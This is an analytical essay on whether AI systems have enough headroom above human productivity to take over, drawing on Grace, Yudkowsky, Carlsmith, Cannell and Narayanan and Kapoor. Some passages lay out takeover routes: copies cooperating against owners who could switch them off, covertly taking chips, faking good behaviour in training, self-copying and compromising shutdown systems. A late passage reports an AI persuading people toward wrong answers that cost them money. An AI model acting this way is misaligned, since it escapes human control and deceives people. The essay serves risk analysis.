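# Headroom above human productivity and what it means for AI takeover

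## What headroom means and why a takeover argument needs it

Headroom is the gap between what people now produce or achieve and the most that anyone could under stated conditions. Many arguments for AI takeover, the possibility that AI systems gain control of the world's future against humanity's wishes, involve an AI that does far more than humanity can, such as designing better weapons, running better companies and building more factories. Whether any AI could do so depends partly on how capable it is and partly on how much room for improvement remains. A faster or cleverer AI would gain little if humanity already produces nearly as much in a year as is possible, but if humanity falls far short of that, an AI that closed the gap might outproduce everyone else put together.

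Headroom covers both the quality of work on a single task and the total quantity of work in a year, and there can be much more room to improve one than the other. Machines may never lay a brick wall much better than a good bricklayer does, but enough of them could lay a thousand times as many walls.

### Three ceilings

A claim that humanity could produce much more needs to state under what conditions. The lowest ceiling in common use is best current practice, which is what today's people could produce with today's machines if every farm, factory and office worked as well as the best of its kind and everyone who wanted work had it. According to UN News (2026), about 186 million people are out of work, or 4.9 per cent of the labour force. Employing them all at average productivity would add only about 5 per cent to world output, so any large headroom below this ceiling must lie in how people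 with jobs do their work. Nearly 300 million of those people earn less than $3 a day.

A second, higher ceiling is full automation with today's technology. Machines do all the mental and physical work that production needs, in the kinds of steel mills, chip plants and solar farms that already exist. This assumes one invention that nobody has yet, robots that can do every manual job, and holds the rest of engineering fixed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the main reason to think that this ceiling is much higher than the first. Up to now human labour has complemented machines, so a country that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to work with them. If AI and dextrous robots could replace almost all skilled labour, that limit would disappear, and factories could make the robots that build the next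 factories. The paper calls the resulting rapid growth in physical output an industrial explosion.

Physical law sets the highest ceiling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that humanity produces roughly 0.01 per cent as much energy as reaches Earth in sunlight, which leaves room for about a ten-thousandfold increase on Earth alone. Solar farms in space could capture over a billion times as much sunlight as reaches Earth. These limits are so high that they hardly ever matter directly to arguments about the next few decades. But even with a ten-thousandfold gap between energy use and sunlight, better organisation might add only a tenth to output, and the gap doesn't show how quickly anyone could build the equipment to close it.

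### Level gains and growth gains

How fast the gap closes, and whether it keeps closing, matters as much as its size. A level gain multiplies yearly output once, after which growth returns to its old rate, whereas a growth gain raises the growth rate.

*IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow by 3.1 per cent in 2026. At a constant growth rate g, output doubles in 0.693/g years, which is about 22 years at 3.1 per cent. If output is 100 today, a sweeping reorganisation doubles it to 200 overnight, and growth then continues at 3.1 per cent, output will be 400 after 22 years instead of 200. The world will stay exactly twice as rich as it would have been without the reorganisation.

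Suppose instead that output stays at 100 on the first day but the growth rate rises tenfold, to 31 per cent. The doubling time drops to 2.2 years. This economy overtakes the reorganised one after about two and a half years. After 22 years it has doubled ten times, and output is near 100,000.

The difference matters greatly for an AI trying to take over. Suppose an AI-run group of companies accounts for 1 per cent of world output. A tenfold level gain lifts its share to about 9 per cent of the new total, where it stays. The group is then a formidable business, but the rest of the world still produces about ten times as much. If the group's output instead doubles every year while everyone else's grows at 3.1 per cent, it passes the rest of the world combined in about seven years. This calculation is greatly simplified, since it assumes that nobody copies the group's methods, taxes it, or refuses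 to sell it land and copper.

Most inventions bring one-time gains in productivity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes this point about research, where a new technology usually multiplies researchers' productivity once at best and so cannot sustain progress by itself. Even when AI improves AI, the gains might peter out. In the paper's example, the first generation of digital researchers doubles the performance of the next, the second improves performance by only a factor of 1.5, and later gains are smaller still. Rapid and lasting progress requires that each doubling of inputs yield at least a doubling of outputs, many times over. In physical production, the corresponding question is whether some input, especially human labour, fails to double with the others.

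### Humanity's year in figures

Any estimate of headroom needs a baseline. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives world output for 2025 as $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates. In April the IMF forecast $126.3 trillion for 2026, and in October it raised the forecast to more than $128 trillion, which Voronoi charted in *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026).

The unemployment figures imply a labour force of about 3.8 billion people, of whom 3.6 billion have work. If we assume that each of them works 2,000 hours a year (forty hours a week for fifty weeks), together they work about 7 trillion hours a year. This total excludes unpaid care and housework, which would add a great deal.

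Energy gives a more physical measure. Total energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, up 1.7 per cent on the year before, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). That is an average of about 19 terawatts, or a little over two kilowatts for each person alive. The think tank Ember, a partner in the review, estimates that two-thirds of global supply is wasted. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* applies that fraction only to fossil fuels, which make up 86 per cent of the total, so combustion losses would be about 57 per cent of global supply. On either estimate, there is some headroom within the existing supply. An electric vehicle, for instance, needs less than a third of the energy of one with a combustion engine.

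Money is the most familiar of these measures and the least trustworthy for questions about takeover. The goods and services the world produced in 2025 were worth $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates but $210.3 trillion at purchasing power parity, which values goods at comparable prices across countries, so that a haircut in a poor country counts for about as much as the same haircut in a rich one. Changes in dollar value over time are also unreliable, because they reflect changes in prices and exchange rates as well as real growth. Between 2020 and 2021 the dollar value of world output rose by 14 per cent, while real growth on the IMF's market-rate measure was 6.5 per cent. In 2025 the corresponding figures were 5.9 and 2.9 per cent.

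Prices also mislead because they tend to fall when something becomes abundant. If AI systems did a hundred times as much legal drafting as lawyers do now and the price fell by 99 per cent, spending on legal drafting would not change, so the gain would not appear in spending figures. Conversely, economic output can grow faster than physical quantities. The Energy Institute reports that over the past 75 years the world economy grew 14-fold while energy demand grew only six-fold. Better engines and a shift towards services each explain part of the gap, but we cannot tell from the totals alone how much each contributed. To judge whether it could win a war of production, a country needs to know how many vehicles, chips and shells its plants can make in a month, and its gross domestic product gives only a rough hint of that.

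### The takeover argument in steps

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, set out the usual case for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI in three parts, then listed what she saw as its gaps. The version below follows hers but splits the last part in two, because headroom enters the argument there.

1. People build AI systems that are somewhat more capable than the most capable human.
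2. Some of these systems pursue goals, because such systems are commercially useful or because training happens to produce them.
3. The goals conflict with human interests so badly that, if the systems got their way, the result would be about as bad for humanity as an empty universe.
4. These systems can achieve far more than humanity can with its own tools. *This step assumes headroom.*
5. The systems use their advantage to take control. They do it quickly, through new technology or superior strategy, or slowly, by gathering resources until humans hold too few to resist.

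Someone could accept the first three steps and still expect humans to stay in charge if the fourth were false and nothing replaced it. A hostile system that can do about as much as humanity already does faces humans who have a large head start in factories, armies, money and legal authority.

The first step compares an AI with one person, while the fourth compares AI systems with everybody. Grace stresses how large this gap is, and it is easy to miss. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with the help of John von Neumann, among the most gifted scientists of the century. On her account, people owe most of their power to coordination and to knowledge saved up by earlier generations, so we should not expect a single mind somewhat better than the best human to outdo a whole society at making weapons. The objection weakens if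 there are millions of copies, and Grace allows that many AI systems together might make great progress. But then the argument depends heavily on the number of copies, and less than it first seemed to on each one being superhuman.

She also raises the difficulty that humans improve too. An AI system that makes art would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps barely faster than an artist in late 2022 using the software then available. A hostile AI gains no lead over people from headroom that they can also reach with AI tools they control. The proceeds of extra output may also go to whoever owns the AI system, which would leave the system itself no more powerful than before. Large headroom therefore helps a takeover only if AI systems capture more of it than their opponents do.

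### An open question and an older certainty

Grace listed headroom as one of the gaps in the argument. She wrote that for AI to vastly surpass people at a task, there has to be ample room above human level, and that the amount of room varies by task. As far as she knew, how much there is in the domains that matter was an open question. She wrote, "My guess is a lot, but it isn't obvious." She also described a world with little headroom. In that world, science has a brief golden age before the easy discoveries run out again. Much better advertisements soon meet much better resistance to advertising. Plans can be only slightly more complicated than present ones, because the world is too unpredictable for anything more elaborate. However intelligent AI becomes in that world, it has little to gain from its intelligence.

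Earlier writing on the subject was much less hesitant. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a short essay from 2011, describes human intelligence as "not a natural plateau" and as an accident of evolution, which had to work with slow neurons and skulls small enough to pass through a birth canal. The essay lists advantages that machines could have. Signals in the brain travel at 75 metres per second or less, and a machine could send them about four million times faster. The brain cannot rapidly perform a computation of more than about a hundred successive steps. A machine could fill a building or a city, come closer to ideal reasoning, and inspect and rewrite its own workings. According to the essay, there is no reason in principle why machines should not one day surpass people at designing technology by the sort of margin they already had in arithmetic.

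This is a strong argument that human brains are not the best possible minds, because the constraints are real and none of them binds a computer. It is much weaker as an argument about how much more a year could yield. Four million times 75 metres per second is the speed of light, so the essay's figure for signals compares a nerve fibre with the upper limit set by physics, and a faster signal makes a cement kiln no quicker. Even in purely mental work, some tasks leave little for a better mind to improve. Grace's guess and the essay's confidence point in the same direction, but only Grace treats the size of the gap as something still to be found out.

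Whether the size of the headroom matters as much as the argument implies depends on two premises. The first is that takeover needs large headroom. The reason to think so is that AI systems would start with almost no property, territory or weapons of their own, and outproducing humanity seems the natural way to make up the deficit. But the brief account of takeover in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* hardly mentions production. It describes an AI that fakes good behaviour during training, copies itself, and compromises the systems people built to shut it down. An AI might do all of that even if the world's total output never rose.

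The other premise is that large headroom requires full automation. The argument for it is that the supply of people limits output as long as production needs them. The argument against it is that closing the gap to best current practice requires no automation, and that an economy that has automated most of its work may gain a good deal before it automates the rest. If both premises are true, a takeover has to wait until robots can do nearly every physical job, and people would probably see that coming. They could not count on that warning if either premise is false.

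## How much AI labour it would take to match humanity's yearly work

AI systems could match the scale of humanity's mental work before its manual work, because anyone with enough money can buy computers, but nobody yet has robots that can do every manual job. People do about 7 trillion hours of paid work a year. We can estimate how many computers would do as much thinking from the speed of chips and rough estimates of the brain's computing power. The result is uncertain by a factor of about ten thousand, but it is still useful because the world's present stock of AI chips falls within that range.

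### One mind against a society

Grace defends measuring AI against all of humanity, a stricter test than measuring it against the cleverest person alive. Grace imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, an ordinary American of today. Fetching water could take Alice all day, whereas Bob can order drinks shipped from other continents. Bob's power comes mostly from the intelligence of the generations between them. Grace adds that even among people alive today, geniuses live much as everyone else does.

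An AI twice as clever as any human would therefore earn a larger share of the technology that everybody can buy, rather than get technology twice as good. Expecting one such AI to outdo the Manhattan Project would be, in Grace's words, "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

She allows one kind of exception. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine, but nobody can solve one of difficulty ten. Society as a whole can't either, so the first AI that can overtakes both the best mathematician and humanity as a whole at once. Parts of research may well be like this, but building a power station mostly takes many hours of ordinary competence.

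The Stone Age comparison is also somewhat weaker for an AI that can read, because most of what Alice lacked is now written down. Some knowledge is passed on only through habit and apprenticeship, or is built into equipment, so that a factory's owner profits from its builders' thinking without being able to explain it. But Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating with one another.

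### From apes to humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, drew nearly the opposite lesson from a longer stretch of history in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He notes that the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans have landed on the Moon. If each improvement to our ancestors' minds had been much harder to find than the last, evolution should have slowed down, and he sees no sign of that in the fossil record. The brain also uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Whenever a more efficient way of thinking evolved, brains could have shrunk without losing ability. They grew instead, so he argues that extra thinking must still have been worth the energy it used. He concludes that modest changes to the design of a mind can bring very large gains, and that we have no reason to expect those gains to stop at the human level.

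The ape comparison is hard to interpret because several things changed at once. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans can talk and write. If language and shared knowledge explain the Moon landing, the comparison is evidence for Grace's view. Cannell (2023) argues roughly this in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. He describes the human brain as an ordinary primate brain that learns about ten times as much, partly because it is three times larger and partly because childhood lasts three times longer. He says this was enough for language, which a species can acquire only once.

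Yudkowsky discusses the same objection at length and replies that people may have only just crossed the threshold. They pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and years of schooling, whereas an AI could copy a finished skill from one machine to another. He doubts that such a young species is already 99 per cent of the way over, and thinks 10 per cent or 0.03 per cent more likely. He also admits that growth records can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains, so the ape comparison leaves the question open.

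His better evidence is about how badly people combine their efforts. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team of more than fifty thousand people, about five thousand of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have played alone, but Kasparov still won. Five thousand copies of the strongest member, able to share their analysis directly, would presumably have done better. Yudkowsky later noted that Kasparov was reading the team's public discussions during the game, which weakens the example.

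Yudkowsky then estimates humanity's computing power. Seven billion people, each with 100 billion neurons, a thousand connections per neuron and a hundred signals a second, come to roughly 10²⁶ operations per second. He thinks this greatly overstates the computing power humanity applies to any particular problem. Most people are not scientists, and scientists spend time on sleep, paperwork and years of learning what others already know. He suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as civilisation effectively applies to a problem such as improving AI software. That is plausible for a problem that few people work on, but it does not apply to humanity's yearly output, most of which comes from billions of people doing ordinary jobs that they are good at.

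### Numbers instead of genius

Grace concludes that we should expect only a society-sized entity to achieve what societies achieve. An AI population could become that large. Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it, so a company that had just trained a human-level system would already own enough chips to run a great many copies. Those copies could earn money to rent more chips and look for ways to run more copies on each chip. If they came to rival the human workforce in number and acted together against people, humanity would face something like a second civilisation, even if none of its members was cleverer than a good engineer.

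This argument requires much less of each AI than Yudkowsky's does, but it requires the copies to cooperate against their owners, who can switch them off. Five companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Extra copies also have to be useful, which is uncertain. Yudkowsky's impression is that science advanced no faster between 1970 and 2010 than in the forty years before, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists. If the reason is that each discovery has to wait for the one before it, a million AI researchers will run into the same limit, though they may avoid it if human institutions are to blame. Yudkowsky leans towards blaming the institutions, but grants that the sociology of science is not his field.

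### From chips to workers

How many copies a given number of chips could run depends on how much computation a human-level mind requires. Carlsmith (2020) made the most careful estimate, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, after consulting more than 30 experts. He measured computing power in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations a machine does each second. He mainly estimated how many operations it would take to reproduce the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks. As checks, he scaled up from parts of the brain whose work computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and calculated a physical upper bound from the brain's energy use.

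The main method gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵, or one petaFLOP/s (PFLOP/s), is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is under a 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. He describes the figures as back-of-the-envelope calculations. They assume that somebody has written or trained the right software, which he warns could be very hard.

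*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a study of how fast an automated economy could grow, uses the central estimate to convert a number of servers into an equivalent number of human workers. The calculation below extends this to the whole world.

1. A current server with eight GPUs, the processors that run most AI, performs about 30 PFLOP/s, enough for 30 brains at once.
2. The server can run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works about 2,000. Each of the 30 brains therefore does the work of 4.4 people, and the server replaces about 130.
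3. At 130 workers per server, replacing the world's 3.6 billion workers takes about 28 million servers.
4. A server costs about $275,000, or $425,000 with its share of the building, cooling, power supply and networking. The total is about $12 trillion.

That cost is a tenth of what the world produced in 2025, or about $3,300 for each worker replaced. At 12 kilowatts per server, the machines would draw roughly 330 gigawatts, less than 2 per cent of the world's energy supply. Matching the hundred thousand people of the Manhattan Project would take about 770 servers costing some $330 million. So if the central estimate is right and the software exists, a medium-sized company could afford to match the factor of a hundred thousand in Grace's argument, which no single mind could match.

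The $12 trillion covers only the thinking. Manual jobs would also need robots, whose cost is not included. Equal hours of thought would also not yield equal output. Many of the world's workers produce little because they have poor tools and no capital, and an AI in the same position would produce little too. But the AI copies could all have expert skills, which the average worker lacks.

### The chips already installed

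Analysts usually count AI chips in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would match their top speed at 8-bit arithmetic. The world had around 20 million H100 equivalents in May, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026). Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that pace it would have reached 38 million by early December. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 very large data centres have a combined capacity of about 12 million H100 equivalents, or 27 per cent of the world's deployed total. That implies a world total of about 44 million, although some of those sites are still under construction. Given these two figures, 40 million is a reasonable round estimate.

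An H100 performs about 2 PFLOP/s at this precision. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the installed chips could run the equivalent of 80 million brains around the clock and do the work of about 350 million people, nearly a tenth of the world's workforce. OpenAI alone had 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, enough to do the work of about 15 million people. The table repeats the calculation across Carlsmith's range.

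| FLOP/s per brain | Workers per server | Servers to replace 3.6 billion workers | Cost | Share of the work that 40 million H100 equivalents could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 13,000 | 280,000 | $0.12 trillion | Ten times over |
| 10¹⁴ | 1,300 | 2.8 million | $1.2 trillion | Nearly all |
| 10¹⁵ | 130 | 28 million | $12 trillion | A tenth |
| 10¹⁶ | 13 | 280 million | $120 trillion | 1 per cent |
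| 10¹⁷ | 1.3 | 2.8 billion | $1,200 trillion | 0.1 per cent |

If matching one human brain takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the world already has about enough chips to match all of humanity's paid thinking and lacks only the software. If it takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, matching that work would cost ten years of world output at today's prices. Neuroscience has not yet ruled out either figure.

Because computing power is growing quickly, the uncertainty matters less than the table suggests. The amount that chipmakers add each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it would rise tenfold every two and a half years and meet the central requirement of about 410 million H100 equivalents around the middle of 2029. A tenfold error in the estimate for the brain would shift that date by only two and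 a half years either way. The calculation is less reliable for the higher estimates, because sustaining that growth for long at close to present prices would mean spending a large part of world output on chips.

Counting operations leaves out chip utilization and memory. Programs seldom keep a chip at its top speed, and if they average a third of it, the same work takes three times as many chips. Carlsmith also cautions that a computer's arithmetic is of no use without enough memory and fast enough access to it. Cannell, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, puts the brain's storage at around 10 terabytes and that of a high-end GPU at 100 gigabytes, so holding one brain's worth of information would take a hundred GPUs. However, copies of a single model can share most of that storage, so a billion clones would cost far less to run than a billion different minds.

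Other omissions have the opposite effect. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. An AI also doesn't need a whole brain's worth of computation for every job. AI systems are typically far cheaper than people on tasks they can already do, such as transcription and routine translation, and the price of any fixed level of ability keeps falling, as Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*.

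Little of this capacity is idle, though. According to Sevilla (2026) in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than supply. To run millions of copies of itself, an AI system would have to outbid current users or take their chips without being noticed.

### Whether the brain is hard to beat

Yudkowsky expects an AI to need far less hardware than these figures imply, partly because he thinks the brain is a poor computer. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information. He estimates that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than such limits require.

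Cannell replies that no practical machine could come close to that limit. The brain performs perhaps 10¹⁴ operations a second on 10 watts. A million-fold improvement would leave about one electronvolt per operation, which he says is too little for reliable conventional computing. Reversible computers could in theory get round the limit by not erasing information, but he expects them to be huge, fragile or made of exotic materials. On this view, the brain is not badly designed just because it is far from the limit, any more than a car is badly designed because it is far slower than light. He also points out that chipmakers are approaching the end of miniaturisation while brains still use less energy than chips.

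Cannell may be right about the energy. At 12 kilowatts for 30 brains, the server uses 400 watts per brain, forty times as much as a human brain. But readers who replied to his essay objected that energy per operation is the wrong measure. A jet uses more energy per mile than a bird, but it is faster and carries more. An AI also isn't limited to the size of a skull or the energy in food. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 400 watts costs $350 a year, and the owner gets the work of more than four people in return. Cannell accepts that energy would not be a tight constraint on the first human-level systems.

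Cannell's argument has more force against the idea that an AI could become vastly more capable within days. If software and chips are already fairly efficient, an AI can't multiply its abilities a million-fold on the computers it already has. It would need many more computers, which take months or years to make. In 2023 he supported this by noting that fewer than a million high-end GPUs existed, so even an AI that seized all of them would soon run short. The stock is now about forty times larger, which weakens that part of the case. His estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain is also higher than Carlsmith's, at perhaps 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on ordinary chips. By that estimate, today's stock could do about 1 per cent of humanity's thinking.

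### How far efficiency could still rise

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate the room for improvement in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. They expect software to improve the most, by about 13 orders of magnitude. A human lifetime of learning takes roughly 10²⁴ operations, and they assume that a model two generations after GPT-4 would take 10²⁹ to train, so training could become five orders of magnitude more efficient by matching the brain. They add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives in focused study and because evolution is unlikely to have produced the best way to learn.

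This is the shakiest of their estimates, and they call the whole exercise a rough research note. Cannell thinks evolution and human researchers have both explored the possibilities widely and keep arriving at much the same methods, which would leave little room for a sudden leap. The estimate is also about the cost of training a model, whereas the number of workers per server depends on the cost of running one. Cheaper training would let more groups build a human-level system, but it wouldn't necessarily let each group run more copies.

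They estimate that the number of chips on Earth could rise by about five orders of magnitude if AI took a hundred times its present share of electricity and solar power raised the energy supply 3,000-fold. That would require an industrial expansion far larger than anything in the table above.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip technology could improve by six orders of magnitude if engineers reached Landauer's limit, which Cannell considers impractical. They also cite an estimate that current chipmaking methods could deliver about 200-fold more operations per joule. On the central estimate, that smaller gain would cut the power needed to match humanity's yearly thinking from 330 gigawatts to about 1.7 gigawatts. OpenAI's data centres already had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

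## Tasks that leave room above human performance, and tasks that do not

If AI companies ran as many AI workers as there are people with jobs, the world would have at least twice as many hours of thought, but the gain would depend on what the new workers thought about. For example, a patient child can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so more thought can't improve on human play. Grace sorts tasks by how much room they leave above human performance. She defines the ceiling as the best that any mind could do at the task, so it can be low even where the physical limits on output are enormous.

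### Where people are already near the limit

Some tasks have a best possible result that people already reach, or nearly reach. Tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw when neither player makes a mistake, so a machine that follows the rules can't win more often than the best humans. Machines can solve a Rubik's cube faster than people, but not much more reliably. Grace adds the example of extracting energy from fuel. A boiler that turns 90 per cent of its fuel's energy into useful heat can be improved to give at most a ninth more heat from the same fuel.

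Other products leave little room because a simple version already delivers most of the value. Grace gives the example of the fork, which is useful mostly because it has prongs on a handle. She supposes that present forks are 95 per cent as good as forks can be. A machine might improve them more than twice as fast as human designers do, but it would run out of improvements after adding about 5 per cent. It is hard to tell how much of the economy resembles the fork. Screws and envelopes clearly do, while treatments for dementia clearly still have much room to improve.

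A task can also leave little room because it is too hard for anyone. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they make the forecast useless. If errors double every two days, measuring the weather twice as accurately adds two days to the useful forecast, and measuring it ten times as accurately adds less than a week. Grace therefore doubts that AI could predict the weather much further ahead than people can. Extra computing power also helps little with some computing tasks. If each extra stop on a delivery round doubled the work of finding the shortest route, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more stops. In practice a delivery firm rarely needs the very shortest route, and a computer can often find one nearly as short with far less work, which leaves little for a more capable machine to improve.

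### Better work and more work

These limits apply to the quality of a single piece of work. The limit on quantity is usually far higher, as with the bricklayer's walls. A weather service that can't forecast further ahead could still issue a separate forecast for every field and street.

The extra work is valuable only if somebody wants what it produces. A billion more perfect games of tic-tac-toe would benefit no one, and a household with enough forks gains little from more of them. But billions of people want more housing, medical care and solar panels than they have, so a world in which machines did every job only as well as a competent person might still produce many times more than ours.

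Grace puts tasks that depend on thinking speed in their own category. In these tasks, doing the same thing twice as fast is twice as good, and thinking takes up most of the time. Writing software probably comes close. An AI could far surpass people at such work without having any ideas that a good programmer would not have had. But if half the time is spent waiting for concrete to set or cells to grow, even instant thought would at most double the speed.

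The kind of improvement that matters for a takeover depends on how the AI attempts it. An AI that planned to outproduce humanity could do so with a large amount of ordinary work. But if its plan relied on a weapon that no human laboratory could design, more ordinary engineering might never be enough.

### Contests against an opponent

In a contest, the value of a performance depends on whether it beats the opponent's. Under the Elo system, a chess player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the available points. A lead of 100 points yields 64 per cent, a lead of 400 yields 91 per cent, and a lead of 800 yields 99 per cent. Beyond that, further skill brings almost nothing against the same opponent, because the stronger player already wins nearly every game. If the opponent keeps improving, though, further skill remains useful. Grace does not know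 how high ratings could go before play became perfect, but suggests that theorists might be able to work it out.

Winning a contest does not always create anything new. Two soft-drink companies, for example, might split a $10 billion market equally. If one buys an AI system that writes better advertisements and its share rises to 70 per cent, it gains $2 billion in sales, its rival loses $2 billion, and people drink as much as before. If the rival then buys the same system, the shares return to half each and both companies have an extra bill. Grace points out that whether such a task has much headroom depends on how the question is asked. AI systems can probably beat people by a wide margin, but the players as a group have nothing more to win.

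Total output is a poor guide to conflict. An army that outmanoeuvres another produces nothing by doing so, but it may end up controlling everything both sides own. Headroom above human performance in contests can therefore matter to a takeover even if it adds nothing to the world's yearly production.

### Clumsy methods

People do some tasks with mental abilities that evolved for something else. A person can hold only a few digits in mind, which makes multiplying long numbers slow and unreliable. The problem itself isn't very hard, so someone could perhaps have predicted before the first calculator that machines would be far better at it. Grace suspects that much expert thought is like this. She seems to use her intuitions about water when she thinks about macroeconomics, and she probably relies on her ability to imagine physical objects when she does mathematics.

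A clumsy method is good evidence that a better one exists, but weaker evidence that the better one would achieve much more. Economists who reasoned perfectly would still fail to foresee some wars, harvest failures and changes of government. How far real economists are from the best possible forecasts depends on how much of their error comes from bad reasoning and how much from unpredictable events.

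### The case that human ability is seldom the limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people already perform close to the best possible level at many of the tasks that writers on AI risk worry about. They argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

Like Grace, Narayanan and Kapoor trace human power to tools and shared knowledge, since people today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors. They grant that human minds have real weaknesses, above all slowness. In chess, people are so slow that someone working with a chess program can hardly do better than copy its moves. But most work does not require long, rapid calculation or split-second reactions. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic system for the fast part, and people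 stay in charge of the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor also insist on comparing AI with people who use AI, and on that comparison they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent.

They expect AI to far surpass people at only a few real-world mental tasks, as it has at chess. In many others, they argue, people are already near the limit, and most of the remaining error is irreducible because the events are partly random. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

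The Brier score, the usual scoring rule for forecasts, shows what irreducible error means. It is the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average score will be *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². If a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning, a forecaster who says 70 per cent will average 0.21, which is the best possible average. One who says 60 per cent will average 0.22. The forecaster's mistake adds 0.01, and the other 0.21 is irreducible error due to chance.

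The formula doesn't settle how much of the error is chance, however. An election may look like a 70 per cent bet to somebody who has read the polls and a 95 per cent bet to somebody who has spoken to every voter. As a forecaster learns more, *p* moves closer to 0 or 1 and the supposedly irreducible part shrinks. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction holds only if AI gains little from reading more or from inferring more from what it reads. They present this as their view of human abilities and don't estimate where the limit lies. They also admit that the predictions need to be more precise, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human faults such as poor calibration and limited patience.

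### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, which also wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should fall at the human level. It also doubts that there is a single human level, because the best forecaster in a village of a hundred people will lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. Training and tools then raise the record further. The paper adds that evolution put no particular pressure on people living on the savannah to forecast as accurately as possible.

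The AI Futures Project uses the history of forecasting as its main example. In 1980, it suggests, Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit of forecasting skill at the level of professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying forecasts systematically around 1985 and later identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did better than anyone before them. By 2010 the apparent limit would have been a single superforecaster, and by 2020 a team of them. Since about 2015, better ways of combining many people's forecasts and new modelling tools have raised it again. The AI Futures Project makes the same argument about persuasion, saying that someone who had never left a small village could not have guessed how charismatic Ronald Reagan or Steve Jobs would be.

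This is a good reason not to assume that today's best team has reached the limit, but it is much weaker evidence of how far away the limit is. Improvements can continue for a long time yet add up to little if each is smaller than the last. Sprinters, for example, keep breaking records, now by hundredths of a second, and no one infers that a person will run 100 metres in five seconds. The AI Futures Project partly concedes this point, allowing that there may not be much room for improvement in forecasting and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well.

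### Forecasting and persuasion put to the test

The forecasting prediction still held in October 2025. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing comparison of people and AI models, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 (lower is better), and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The models had been improving steadily, and the institute projected that they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

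If that trend held, the best models are now about as good as superforecasters. A tie would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who said only that AI would not do meaningfully better, but any further meaningful improvement would. The projection may underestimate the models, because AI progress in mathematics and software sped up so much during 2026. ForecastBench is an imperfect test of the prediction because it mixes political questions with others about prices and economic statistics, where a model might do well without understanding politics.

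The prediction about persuasion is more doubtful, though that depends on what counts as acting against one's own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor object that in many tests of AI persuasion, subjects lose nothing by being persuaded. In one set of tests, researchers asked people afterwards whether they believed a claim. In another, being persuaded meant giving a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do unprompted.

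Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues answered part of this objection in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). They paid people to answer quiz questions correctly and had them chat with either a human persuader or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer, and the human persuaders could earn bonuses for succeeding. The AI succeeded more often in both directions, and the people it steered towards wrong answers earned less money as a result.

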